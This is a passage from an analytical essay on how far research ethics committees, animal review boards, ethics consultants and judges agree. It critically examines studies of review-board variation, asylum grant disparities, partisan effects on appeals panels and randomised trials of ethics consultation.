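| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51% |
| Sleep boxes | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 39% |

The first row gives final opinions, and the other two give opinions formed without a chance to question anyone. This probably makes the HRA's exercises look worse than ordinary review. In the premature-baby trial, 11 committees asked for written answers before deciding, and nine of them then approved it. Some of the committees that rejected the herbal trial might also have changed their minds, since two-thirds of the 15 raised worries about side effects or worsening infections that the researchers had tried to address in their documents.

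Members also knew that the shared application was an exercise. Trace and Kolstoe thought that some committees overcompensated by commenting on everything, while others said surprisingly little, perhaps because real applications were waiting. The choice of cases also affected the results. A placebo-controlled trial of herbal medicine is contentious among doctors, and a researcher studying disagreement has little reason to circulate a routine questionnaire. The percentages in the table are therefore poor estimates of how often English committees would differ over an ordinary study.

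The minutes of the herbal exercise did not make clear why some committees refused outright when others with similar concerns gave a provisional opinion. The sleep-box minutes were clearer. Committees refused because of safety concerns or because the study would recruit vulnerable young mothers. Some other committees, reviewing the same study, considered those mothers a necessary part of the research.

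Trace and Kolstoe also measured whether committees noticed the same things. They sorted the comments in the minutes into themes, and called a theme a "top theme" if more than half the committees discussed it. A committee's consistency score is the share of the themes it raised that were top themes. The average was 0.23 for the herbal trial, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for the premature-baby trial, and only one of the 47 sets of minutes scored above 0.5. Most of the themes a typical committee raised were therefore ones that at least half the committees did not discuss.

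A committee can lower its score by being thorough. One committee in the herbal exercise raised five top themes among 35 and scored 0.14, while another raised only three among 14 and scored 0.21, despite missing more of the points that most committees thought worth discussing. The coding also ignored whether a comment was favourable or hostile. All 12 committees in the premature-baby trial mentioned opt-out consent, so it counts as a subject of perfect agreement, although it is the subject on which they split. Many of the themes that committees did not share were administrative, such as corrections to information sheets and consent forms. The low scores are therefore good evidence that committees spend much of their time on points that other committees would let pass, but much weaker evidence of a clash of values.

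### Flaws planted on purpose

The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises a study published in 1982, in which Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent three research protocols to the boards of 32 major US universities with medical colleges. Twenty-two boards reviewed them. Every protocol had serious ethical problems, flaws in its scientific design and an incomplete consent form. A substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Most boards objected to the consent forms but did not consistently identify the same deficiencies.

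Because Goldman and Katz put the flaws in the protocols themselves, this experiment comes closer than most to a test of validity. A board that approved one of the protocols had either missed a flaw or seen it and let it through. However, Goldman and Katz also decided what counted as a flaw. The chair of one participating board rejected the conclusion that boards needed more regulation to make them consistent, and replied that judging scientific design was not part of a board's job. If that is right, a board could approve a badly designed study without making an error.

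A board has to weigh risks against benefits, and a study too badly designed to answer its question has no scientific benefit to weigh. England's HRA now puts scientific design first in its list of matters for committees to consider. But in 1982 American boards disagreed about the scope of their task, and some of what Goldman and Katz recorded as inconsistency in ethics may have been disagreement about who should check the science. It is also unclear how far the boards differed in their final verdicts. *Differences between research ethics committees*, a review of the evidence on variation by Edwards, Stone and Swift (2007), lists no split between approval and rejection for this experiment.

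### Animal experiments reviewed twice

At American institutions, the committees that approve experiments on animals are separate from the boards for human research but do a similar job. They read a scientist's protocol and decide whether the harm is acceptable. In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) drew a random sample of these committees, and 50 took part. Each sent in three protocols on animal behaviour that it had recently reviewed, and another participating committee reviewed them again. Across the 150 protocols, the first and second decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee had disapproved a proposal, the other usually approved it.

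This design avoids several weaknesses of the English exercises, because the protocols were real and recent and the study did not rely on a single notorious case. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* (Rice, 2011) quotes Plous and Herzog's finding that agreement "did not exceed chance levels" whether or not the experiments were painful or fatal to the animals. Rice, a physician who argues that review of human research is too burdensome and review of animal research too lax, reads the study as evidence that committees favour their own colleagues. By Rice's account, the home committees had approved almost all the protocols, and outside committees were far less willing to approve them.

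If the home committees did approve nearly everything, however, the comparison could not reveal much about shared standards. Suppose the first committees had refused only three of the 150 protocols, and the second committees refused 30 percent of whatever they saw. Even if the second committees turned down two of the same three, chance alone would produce at least that much agreement more than a fifth of the time, so a statistical test would show no significant relationship. The study would still be evidence that approval depended on which committee saw the protocol, but the committees might differ in overall strictness rather than in their judgments about particular experiments. Such a difference could come from favouritism, or from the home committee knowing the laboratory and being able to ask questions, while the second had only the paperwork.

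Reviewers judged 61 percent of the protocols to be hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing in their reasons for using that type and number of animals. Some of the disagreement between committees probably arose because they had to guess what a scientist meant to do and guessed differently.

*Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) reports that Plous and Herzog also compared reviewers' ratings of separate aspects of each protocol. The reviewers disagreed significantly on every aspect except the pain the animals could expect, which was the only one for which they had detailed criteria for classifying cases. Detailed criteria may well help reviewers agree, but pain may also be easier to rate than the value of an experiment. Because only one aspect had such criteria, these results can't separate the two explanations.

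Rebecca Dresser found a similar division in an earlier study, published in 1989 and also described by Varga. She gave four invented protocols to 32 American animal research committees. The committees generally agreed that the scientists should change the procedures to reduce pain and distress, but they agreed less about how to decide whether the experiments justified using animals at all.

### Local reviews of one shared protocol

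Medical studies run at many hospitals provide a natural version of the experiment, because for decades each hospital's own board often had to approve the same protocol. The cases were real, and the boards' decisions had consequences. But a published comparison of the hospitals in a trial usually includes only boards that approved the protocol.

Silverman, Hull and Sugarman (2001), in *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions*, compared 16 boards whose hospitals had joined a trial of two ways of ventilating patients with acute lung injury. Many such patients are too ill to give consent themselves. One board waived the requirement for informed consent. Five let researchers obtain consent by telephone, and three allowed them to enrol prisoners. The consent forms that the boards approved ranged from an eighth-grade to a university reading level.

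The forms also allow a rare check against a written standard. US federal regulations list the basic elements of informed consent, and only three of the 16 forms contained them all. Six forms lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. The boards' different policies on telephone consent might be legitimate discretion, or indeterminacy in Fischman's terms. The missing elements are harder to defend that way. Most of the boards missed a requirement they could have checked against a list, which suggests that some inconsistency between boards does not come from difficult questions of value.

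Boards even differ about how much scrutiny the same study needs. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a study of hospital improvement through 14 boards. Twelve approved it through the quicker procedure for low-risk research, and two took it to a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent. Larson and colleagues (2004) found similar variation in the type and length of review when they submitted one study to the boards of 68 American hospitals.

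Local requirements sometimes change the research. Rice describes a study of the quality of cancer care that involved 65 institutions. Boards at Harvard, the RAND research organisation and the National Cancer Institute had already approved the protocol and consent form, but 20 local boards required changes to the protocol and 35 required changes to the consent form. Six insisted that a patient's doctor actively agree before the researchers could approach the patient, which severely limited recruitment.

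European ethics committees reached contradictory decisions on a genetic study called GenOSept. The study collected blood from intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to look for genes that affect survival. Many of the patients could not consent. Researchers submitted the study in 18 countries between 2005 and 2007, according to *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* (Tridente, Holloway and colleagues, 2019). In 14 countries, every participating unit received approval. In Italy, only 14 of the 22 willing units did, in Israel five of nine, and in Germany 12 of 15. In Portugal, a local committee and the national committee both rejected the study, mainly because one of the scientific partners was a company and they feared commercial use of tissue and genetic data.

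National laws explain part of this variation. Austrian law, for example, required patients to consent personally, so the researchers had to exclude everyone who could not. But committees in Italy, Israel and Germany also disagreed with others in their own country, under the same national legal system. Some Italian committees objected to taking blood from an unconscious patient or to doing genetic research on people who could not consent, and others allowed it.

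Centralised review can hide disagreement without necessarily reducing it, so uniform approval in 14 of 18 countries is only limited evidence that committees agree. Eight of the 18 countries used a single national or regional committee. Splits were possible only in the ten where local hospital committees also had a say, and in a few of those the study involved only one or two intensive-care units. Gale and colleagues make the same point about Britain, where a researcher needs approval from only one committee for a study at many sites.

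### Opposite verdicts or different conditions

Edwards, Stone and Swift provide the main evidence that committees are more consistent than these findings suggest. Of the 26 reports they reviewed, only five described some committees approving a study that others rejected. In the rest, committees differed over the changes they wanted. Trace and Kolstoe also read the earlier literature as showing that committees are fairly consistent in their final opinions but often inconsistent in their reasons. On this view, committees mostly agree about which studies should go ahead, and researchers' complaints are about paperwork.

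*Institutional Review Board Assessment* explains why this might be so. Few researchers now propose anything plainly unethical, and any competent board should catch those who do. Boards mostly refine acceptable studies so that participants do not face unnecessary risks. There may be several reasonable ways to do this, and two boards that choose different ones have not contradicted each other.

Some of the changes are trivial and don't reflect moral disagreement. Rice cites a trial in Parkinson's disease in which 76 percent of local boards' changes to the consent form consisted of the institution's standard wording. No board made a substantive change to the protocol, and the process cost more than $100,000.

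Still, agreement on verdicts is less impressive than it sounds, because boards hardly ever refuse a study. The National Academies summarise a year's work by one American hospital board, which handled 168 new protocols and disapproved none. It deferred 13 (7.7 percent) and approved the others, mostly with comments. Its scientists later resubmitted nine of the deferred studies and obtained approval, and dropped the other four. Two boards that deferred studies at this rate by drawing lots would agree on about 86 percent of first decisions. A review that counts how many reports contain a split cannot allow for this chance agreement.

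A request for changes can also hide a refusal. Two of the three committees that rejected the premature-baby trial had first asked the researchers to replace opt-out consent with a form for parents to sign. Gale and colleagues had decided in advance not to make this change, so both committees rejected the trial. Most ordinary applicants would have supplied the form so that they could start their study. The committees would then have recorded 11 approvals and one rejection, and the chance that two committees differed would have fallen from 41 percent to 17 percent, even though the committees would have disagreed just as much about whether opt-out consent is acceptable.

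Edwards and colleagues are right that flat contradictions are uncommon, and citing Plous and Herzog alone gives too bleak a picture of research review. But the count by Edwards and colleagues understates disagreement about principles, because most of it disappears when applicants comply with the boards' conditions. A fairer measure would separate conditions that change what happens to participants, such as who must consent and who may take part, from conditions about wording. By that measure, the lung-injury boards, the cancer-care boards and the English committees each disagreed among themselves about something important, though they also agreed about much else.

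### Consultants and judges

Comparable studies of hospital ethics are scarcer. In a 1993 survey, Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking gave ethics consultants written descriptions of patients in a persistent vegetative state and asked what they would recommend about life-prolonging treatment. The consultants' recommendations for the same patient varied. *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (Fox, Daskal and Stocking, 2007) is a follow-up to that survey.

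Patients in this state cannot say what they want, and doctors can offer little hope of improvement. A consultant therefore has few medical facts to rely on and must decide whose wishes count and whether continued life in this state is a benefit. Such cases are a demanding test of whether consultants agree, and agreement would probably be higher where better information could settle the matter.

A questionnaire also leaves out the conversations that, in Annas and Grodin's experience, resolve most disputes. Two consultants who would disagree on paper might give the same advice after hearing from a daughter what the patient used to say about life support. Consultants who would agree on paper could also end up disagreeing at the bedside, because each would ask the family different questions and learn different facts. Written vignettes give every consultant the same facts, which makes the comparison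 possible, but they don't show whether the consultants would have gathered the same facts themselves.

The classic study of judges is *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), by Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. They sent identical files on convicted offenders to 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont and asked what sentence each would impose. In an extortion case, one judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and another chose three years and no fine. In 16 of 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison at all.

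These figures helped persuade reformers that sentencing was arbitrary, but they exaggerate the typical disagreement. If each of 50 judges independently had a 95 percent chance of choosing prison in a given case, all 50 would choose it only about 8 percent of the time, yet two judges picked at random would disagree less than 10 percent of the time. The gap between the harshest and most lenient sentences also tends to widen as more judges take part. The average difference between two judges would better show how much an offender's sentence depends on which judge hears the case. Even so, a gap of 17 years for the same file is hard to explain by the number of judges alone.

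The judges worked from written cases, and their sentences were not imposed on anyone. In court, they would have seen the offender and heard from lawyers on both sides, and a colleague or an appeal court might have noticed an extreme sentence. Those conditions would not necessarily make their sentences more alike, however, because judges may also react differently to an offender's manner or a lawyer's skill.

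Unlike the judges, each English research committee had pooled its members' views, which can cancel individual errors. The committees still split nine to three on the premature-baby trial, probably because members of the same committee hear the same arguments from each other and settle on a shared position, which reduces differences within committees more than between them.

### Whether the boards were right

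Most of the committees may have been wrong about at least one feature of the premature-baby trial. Ten of the 12 objected to telling parents that their babies might be safer in the trial. Gale and colleagues argue that researchers have a duty to tell people about possible benefits as well as risks, though they concede that the evidence for such benefits is disputed. If that evidence is good, the ten committees wanted to withhold something that parents ought to know.

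Outsiders can also look for errors by grading research that boards have already approved. In the 1990s, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which the US government had set up to examine past abuses, reviewed 125 research protocols that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. According to the National Academies, two people, at least one of them a committee member, read the documents for each study and rated it from 1 (no ethical concerns) to 5 (serious concerns). Fourteen percent received a 4 or a 5, and all of those carried more than minimal risk. Common faults included consent forms suggesting that patients might benefit from an experimental drug when this was highly unlikely.

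That proportion is worrying, though two-thirds of the sample involved radiation, and the ratings are one more group's judgment. The exercise also covered only approved studies, so it could reveal boards being too lenient but not boards refusing or delaying good research.

Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, examined 43 studies of American research ethics boards. They found ample evidence that boards differ in how they apply the federal rules, how long they take and what they decide, but little evidence about how well they protect research participants. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, found 198 articles from around the world. Sixteen of these discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, and none gave a working definition of either.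 Most of the 198 relied on surveys or administrative records, and only seven studied research participants.

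## Court records in which judges are assigned at random

Researchers can compare judges who never decide the same case if the court assigns cases by lot, or by a rota that ignores what the cases are about. Over several hundred cases, each judge gets much the same mix of strong and weak claims, so a wide gap in results must come from the judges. Ordinary court files can therefore be used as a natural experiment with hundreds of thousands of real cases.

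### What a gap between two judges proves

Luck still makes the caseloads slightly uneven. Suppose the average judge in a court would grant 40 percent of its claims. A colleague with the same standard who hears 100 of those claims, drawn at random, will grant between about 30 and 50 of them 19 times in 20. Over 1,000 claims, the range narrows to about 37 to 43 percent. In a court of 30 judges who all share that standard, one or two would fall outside the range by luck alone, so a single unusual grant rate is weak evidence that a judge applies a different standard unless the gap is much larger.

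Suppose one judge grants 70 percent of a large number of claims and another grants 20 percent. If both decided the same 100 claims, they would disagree about at least 50 (70 − 20) and at most 90 (70 + 20). If their decisions were unrelated, they would disagree about 62. If each claim has one right answer, at least 50 of the two judges' 200 decisions would be wrong.

### Asylum claims

The largest gaps come from American immigration courts, which belong to the Department of Justice. Their judges decide whether people who say they would face persecution at home may stay in the United States. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) covers decisions from January 2000 to August 2004 and concentrates on applicants from 15 countries whose nationals often win asylum. Within each court, administrators spread new cases evenly among the judges without considering the merits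 of the cases. There were small exceptions, such as returning cases, which usually went back to their first judge, and cases that administrators sometimes moved to even out workloads.

In New York, judges' grant rates for these countries ranged from 6 to 91 percent, and the court average was 52 percent. One Miami judge granted 27 of 958 claims. At the Miami average of 23 percent, that judge would have granted about 220.

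The gaps were just as wide among applicants from a single country. The table shows the strictest and most lenient judge in each of the four largest courts, leaving out judges who had heard fewer than 50 such claims. The last column is calculated as in the example above.

| Court and applicants | Strictest judge | Court average | Most lenient judge | Smallest share these two judges would decide differently |
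|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% | 83% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% | 91% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% | 81% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% | 72% |

These pairs are the extremes, and most pairs would disagree less often. Fischman's estimate of average inconsistency for Chinese applicants in New York, between 29 and 52 percent, is a better guide to the typical risk. But large deviations were common in Miami, where half the judges had a Colombian grant rate more than 50 percent above or below the court's average, meaning below 15 or above 45 percent. Some smaller courts were much more uniform. In Baltimore and Orlando, no judge's grant rate for the 15 countries was that far from the court's average, though each court had only four judges with enough cases to count.

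Gaps between cities are less informative, because where applicants live determines which court hears them. Chinese applicants won 7 percent of their cases in Atlanta and 76 percent in Orlando. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues know of no reason why Orlando should attract far more genuine refugees than Atlanta, but they can't rule it out the way random assignment does for two judges in one building.

The same caution applies to explanations of the gaps. Applicants with a lawyer won 45.6 percent of the time and those without one 16.3 percent, but lawyers may pick the stronger claims, which would explain part of the gap. Female judges granted asylum in 53.8 percent of cases and male judges in 37.3 percent. An applicant's chances depended on which judge the court assigned, but the judge's sex may not be the cause, because female and male judges may differ in other ways, such as their earlier careers.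 Among the asylum officers who interview many applicants before any judge sees them, men granted asylum slightly more often than women, at 44 percent against 41.

An asylum judge must decide both whether the applicant's story would qualify for asylum if true and whether it is true. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expect more variation in the second judgment, because credibility is harder to assess. Their figures can't separate the two, so an unknown part of the disparity comes from disagreement about whom to believe rather than about what counts as persecution. In one regional office, 15 of 39 asylum officers were far from the office's average on Indian claims, with grant rates from 3 to 88 percent. Yet only one officer in 11 there was far from the average across all the main refugee-producing countries. Officers who otherwise granted asylum at similar rates disagreed about Indian claims, which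 is an example of pattern noise. The researchers suggest that the officers disagreed about the extent of persecution in India or of fraud among Indian applicants.

### Newer asylum figures

Wide gaps persisted in the following decades. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a nonpartisan group that collects government records, compares judges over the six years to August 2025. Judges' asylum grant rates ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 percent in San Francisco and from 2.6 to 92.4 percent in New York. In Boston, Sacramento and Arlington, the strictest and most lenient judges were about 85 percentage points apart.

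These ranges are weaker evidence than the older ones because they combine applicants of all nationalities and several very different years. A judge who heard most of their claims in 2022 faced different policies, and perhaps different applicants, from one who heard most of theirs in 2025. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), a judge's rate also depends on the kinds of case the judge hears and on whether the applicants are in detention.

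More than half of applicants won asylum for part of President Biden's term. That fell to 19.2 percent by August 2025 and 5.5 percent by June 2026. The government had replaced many judges by then, but most of those who stayed also denied asylum more often. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the start, by an average of 33 percentage points. Cases weren't randomly assigned to years, so TRAC's figures can't separate the effect of judges' standards from that of new rules or weaker claims.

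Two judges who each grant only 5.5 percent of claims can disagree about at most 11 percent of them, so a court that refuses nearly all claims will necessarily look consistent.

### Party and colleagues on appeals panels

Asylum judges sit alone, but in the federal courts of appeals, which review the decisions of trial courts and some agencies, three judges usually hear a case together. For *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) collected 4,958 published decisions on politically contested subjects, with 14,874 individual votes. They used the party of the president who appointed each judge as a rough measure of the judge's politics, and classed each vote as liberal or conservative. For example, they classed a vote for a worker who alleged sex discrimination as liberal.

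Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51 percent of the time and Republican appointees 38 percent. A judge's two colleagues affected the judge's vote about as much as the judge's own party did. The table shows how both effects varied by subject.

| Subject | Liberal votes, Republican appointees | Liberal votes, Democratic appointees | Rise in liberal votes when both colleagues are Democratic rather than Republican appointees |
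|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action | 48% | 74% | 26 points |
| Sex discrimination | 35% | 51% | 21 points |
| Abortion | 49% | 70% | 7 points |
| Death penalty | 20% | 42% | 1 point |
| Criminal appeals | 33% | 36% | None |
| Government taking of property | 23% | 20% | None |
| Limits on Congress's power over commerce | 95% | 99% | 1 point |

Sunstein and colleagues found no party effect in the last three subjects, although lawyers argue fiercely about all of them. On abortion and the death penalty, party mattered but the other judges on the panel made no reliable difference, so judges seemed to vote their own convictions.

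Elsewhere, the influence of colleagues could offset the effect of a judge's party. In subjects where party affected votes, a Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees voted liberally 44 percent of the time, about as often as a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees (45 percent). The gap was widest when all three judges were appointed by presidents of the same party, at 30 percent for Republican appointees and 63 percent for Democratic ones. The votes alone don't show whether a judge in the minority was persuaded or merely thought a dissent not worth the trouble.

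Litigants care more about the panel's ruling than about individual votes. In the whole sample, panels of three Republican appointees ruled liberally in 34 percent of cases. The share was 39 percent with one Democratic appointee, 50 percent with two and 61 percent with three. Votes did not simply follow party, because two judges are enough to decide a case, yet replacing the only Republican appointee with a third Democratic one raised the liberal share by 11 points.

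Politics may still affect appeals that end in a unanimous ruling, as most do. A panel of three Democratic appointees and a panel of three Republican appointees could each be unanimous and still reach opposite results, so agreement within one panel is weak evidence that a different panel would have agreed with it.

### How far the party effect extends

Sunstein and colleagues deliberately chose controversial subjects for their 2004 study, and expected much smaller differences on other subjects. Harry Edwards, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, had long argued that law rather than politics decides most appeals. *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen, 2024) tested this on about 670,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, including the unpublished rulings that earlier researchers had mostly left out. In about 550,000 of them,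 one side seemed weaker than the other, as when a prisoner sues the authorities or a customer sues a bank.

After allowing for differences between courts, years and types of case, Cohen found that the weaker side won 13 percent of the time before three Republican appointees and 20 percent before three Democratic ones. A greater willingness to overturn trial courts does not fully explain this gap, because panels with more Democratic appointees were generally less likely to overturn the decision when the government appealed in a criminal case or an institution appealed against an individual. Even in civil cases on subjects with no obvious political content, the weaker side's chances were 44 percent better before an all-Democratic panel. In the version published in 2025, Cohen reports an association between the panel's politics and the result in types of case that make up about 90 percent of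 the courts' work.

Cohen also found the party effect in criminal appeals, where the 2004 study had found none. Defendants won 11 percent of the time before three Republican appointees and 16 percent before three Democratic ones. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the 2004 study could easily have missed a five-point difference. Sunstein and colleagues had 1,176 criminal cases, all published and from only three of the courts, while Cohen had about 199,000. If a tenth of the 1,176 cases went to all-Democratic panels, as in Cohen's data, the margin of error on defendants' success rate before those panels would be about nine points either way.

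Cohen describes the overall change, from 13 to 20 percent, as a 53 percent increase in the weaker side's chances, which is correct but makes the change sound larger than it is. By the reasoning used for the two asylum judges, an all-Republican and an all-Democratic panel would disagree in between 7 and 33 percent of these cases. They would therefore reach the same result at least two-thirds of the time, usually with the weaker side losing. Edwards was right that most appeals would end the same way before either panel, but wrong if he meant that politics affects only a few notorious disputes.

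A judge's politics may also affect how the judge treats other judges. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia 2024, revised 2026) examined more than 400,000 appeals to see whether panels go easier on trial judges appointed by their own party. It found no significant sign of this in appeals before 2000. In published cases after 2000, panels of three Democratic appointees overturned trial judges appointed by Republicans about 1.6 percentage points more often than those appointed by Democrats. For panels of three Republican appointees, the gap was about 1.3 points in the other direction. The pattern held among appeals judges appointed before 2000, so new appointments can't be the whole explanation.

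A Democratic panel may uphold a Democratic trial judge because it agrees with the decision, rather than out of favouritism. Cohen and Dehejia lean towards this explanation, because the effect was strongest in ideological disputes, where judges of the same party are most likely to think alike. Random assignment can't settle the matter, because it gives each panel a similar mix of appeals but the decisions of Democratic and Republican trial judges may still differ.

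The assignment of judges to appeals panels is not perfectly random either. Courts work around holidays, the preferences of semi-retired judges and conflicts of interest. Cohen cites two studies that concluded these departures were small and unrelated to what researchers want to measure. Cohen and Dehejia also ran balance checks, which test whether the cases sent to different kinds of panel differed in features settled before the assignment. They found no such differences, which would tend to appear if a clerk had been steering certain cases to certain judges.

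### Parole rulings before and after meals

A study of Israeli parole hearings shows what can go wrong when cases are not assigned at random. It covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight experienced judges on 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How Extraneous Factors Impact Judicial Decisionmaking* (2011). Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso found in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011) that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after the break. They concluded that legally irrelevant factors can sway judges, and speculated that mental fatigue might be the cause.

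That conclusion holds only if the cases heard just before a break were as strong as those heard just after it. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon objected, in the same journal, that the order of cases wasn't random. The parole board tried to finish the cases from one prison before it took a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners were less likely to win parole whenever they were heard, so the success rate would have fallen during each session even if the judges never tired. The original researchers replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

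A second objection is that judges choose when to stop for a break. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the study overestimated the effect. Favourable rulings tend to take longer than refusals. Suppose a grant takes seven minutes and a refusal five, and the judge can guess from the file which is more likely. With six minutes left before lunch, a sensible judge will start a case that looks like a refusal and leave a likely grant until the afternoon. Even if hunger has no effect, the last ruling before lunch will then nearly always be a refusal, and the first one afterwards will often be a grant.

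Judges may still become harsher as they tire. But a fall in favorable rulings from 65 percent to almost nothing is far too large to attribute to hunger when the people running the hearings influenced the order of cases. The gaps between asylum judges are even larger, but they are easier to believe because the clerk who assigned an Albanian's claim in New York didn't first sort the claims by strength.

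### Cases that never reach a judgment

Court records leave out disputes that people settle, abandon or never bring. Sunstein and colleagues point out that the law constrains people most in disputes that never reach a court, because both sides can see who would win. Judges of either party would agree about nearly all of those. The disputes that do reach a court are the doubtful ones, and the appeals in their study were even more doubtful, because someone had thought the trial court's decision worth challenging. Judges would probably disagree about a much smaller share of all legal disputes than of the disputes in these studies.

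American asylum cases go through a similar filter. Asylum officers grant about 35 percent of the claims they decide and send most of the others to immigration judges, who therefore see fewer of the clearest claims. But doubtful claims can't fully explain the disparity, because the officers see claims before the judges do, receive them at random within each office, and still vary widely in their decisions. In one office, 31 of 52 officers had grant rates for Chinese applicants more than 50 percent above or below the office average. One officer refused all 273 of their Chinese applicants, while a colleague granted 68 percent.

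Selection can also hide disagreement between judges. Suppose people with weak claims settle or give up after drawing a strict judge, but continue before a lenient one. The strict judge is left with stronger claims and grants a larger share of them, so the two judges' grant rates move closer together. Random assignment guarantees similar caseloads only at the moment of assignment, so a researcher who counts only final judgments may underestimate how much the assigned judge mattered.

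### Which judge is right

A judge whose decisions are unusual may still be a good judge. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues say that a judge with a very high grant rate may be deciding fairly while stricter colleagues pull the court's average down. Cohen likewise takes no view on whether Democratic appointees protect weaker parties too much or Republican appointees protect them too little. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend better training and more independent appeals, not quotas. In *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, the immigration-law scholar Stephen Legomsky, who wrote a response to their study, also cautions against drastic remedies.

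Later events occasionally show that a decision was wrong. Schrag, who co-wrote *Refugee Roulette*, also wrote a book with David Ngaruri Kenney, who had fled to the United States after being tortured and nearly executed. An asylum officer turned Kenney down, and his case went to the judge with the lowest grant rate in her court, who also refused it. A single member of the immigration appeals board then ruled against him, as did the federal appeals court that least often sent such cases back for reconsideration. Kenney had to return to Africa, where he narrowly escaped murder. Few refused applicants have someone to record what happens to them, and a false claim that succeeds is even less likely to come to light, because the person who made it has good reason to keep quiet.

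## Trials and reforms: does review, or a change in review, improve results?

Comparing boards or judges shows how much a decision depends on who makes it, but not whether review helps patients, research subjects or defendants. Testing that requires introducing a review, or changing its rules, and comparing the results. Hospital ethics has the best evidence of this kind because doctors have tested ethics consultation in randomised trials. The evidence on research boards and criminal courts comes mainly from reforms meant to make decisions quicker or more uniform.

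### Ethics consultation in intensive care

The largest trial is *Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting* (Schneiderman and colleagues, 2003). Nurses in intensive care units at seven American hospitals identified 551 adults whose treatment had caused a conflict over values or was about to. The conflicts included doctors disagreeing about whether to continue aggressive treatment and families disagreeing with staff who thought further care futile. A computer randomly assigned 278 patients to an offer of ethics consultation and 273 to usual care. The consultant identified the ethical problem, set out options for the people involved, offered a further meeting and wrote a note in the patient's record.

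Mortality did not differ significantly, at 63 percent with the offer of consultation and 58 percent without it. But among the patients who died, those in the consultation group spent an average of 8.66 days in hospital, compared with 11.62 in the usual-care group. They also spent 1.4 fewer days in intensive care and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator.

Many patients did not receive the care the computer had assigned them. In the usual-care group, 77 had a consultation anyway, and in the consultation group, 67 did not. The critical-care doctor Uday Nanavaty argues in Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* that this makes it hard to attribute the shorter stays to the consultations. However, such mixing usually makes two groups more alike, so it is more likely to have hidden part of an effect than to have created one.

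Comparing only patients who died is a more serious weakness, because consultation may have influenced who died. A five-percentage-point rise in mortality would mean about 13 extra deaths, and if those patients died quickly, the average stay would fall even if nobody else's treatment changed. But this could explain less than a third of the difference that Schneiderman and colleagues found. Even if all 13 had died on the day they entered the trial, the average would have fallen only from 11.6 days to about 10.7.

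If consultation shortens disputes, it might do more good before they start. Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, including Schneiderman, tested this idea in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (2013). They randomly assigned 384 patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care at a San Francisco hospital. In the intervention group, a bioethicist looked for conflicts whether or not anyone had reported one. According to *Do we understand the intervention?* (Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues, 2019), the bioethicist reviewed the case, talked to the patient, relatives and staff, and tried to prevent conflict by supplying information, improving communication or raising the question of a do-not-resuscitate order. If that was not enough, a formal consultation followed.

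The intervention made no detectable difference. Among patients who died, hospital stays averaged 23 days with it and 21 without, and costs were $167,350 with it and $164,670 without. Patients and staff did not rate the care more highly. But only 108 patients died, and the reported figures for ventilator time imply a margin of error of roughly five days either way, so the trial can't rule out the 1.7-day reduction that the earlier trial found. It is better evidence against sending an ethicist to every long-stay patient, since many of them may have no dispute to resolve.

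In *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014) studied 62 patients in three surgical intensive care units in Taiwan whose doctors and nurses had requested an ethics consultation. They randomly assigned 33 of the patients to receive one. The median hospital stay was 25 days in the consultation group and 70 days in the other group. Staff and family reached a consensus about the goal of care for 85 percent of patients in the consultation group and 24 percent in the other.

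Both results are less impressive than they look. The median stays after the dispute arose were 7 and 21 days, a gap of only 14 days, so most of the 45-day gap in total stay must have developed before the dispute. The groups evidently differed from the start, as small groups often do even after random assignment, so some of the 14-day gap may also be due to chance.

Consensus was measured differently in the two groups. In the consultation group, it meant that someone had followed one of the consultant's suggestions, while in the usual-care group it meant that the family and staff had agreed on a goal. A family that gave in to a consultant's suggestion while still objecting could therefore count as part of a consensus.

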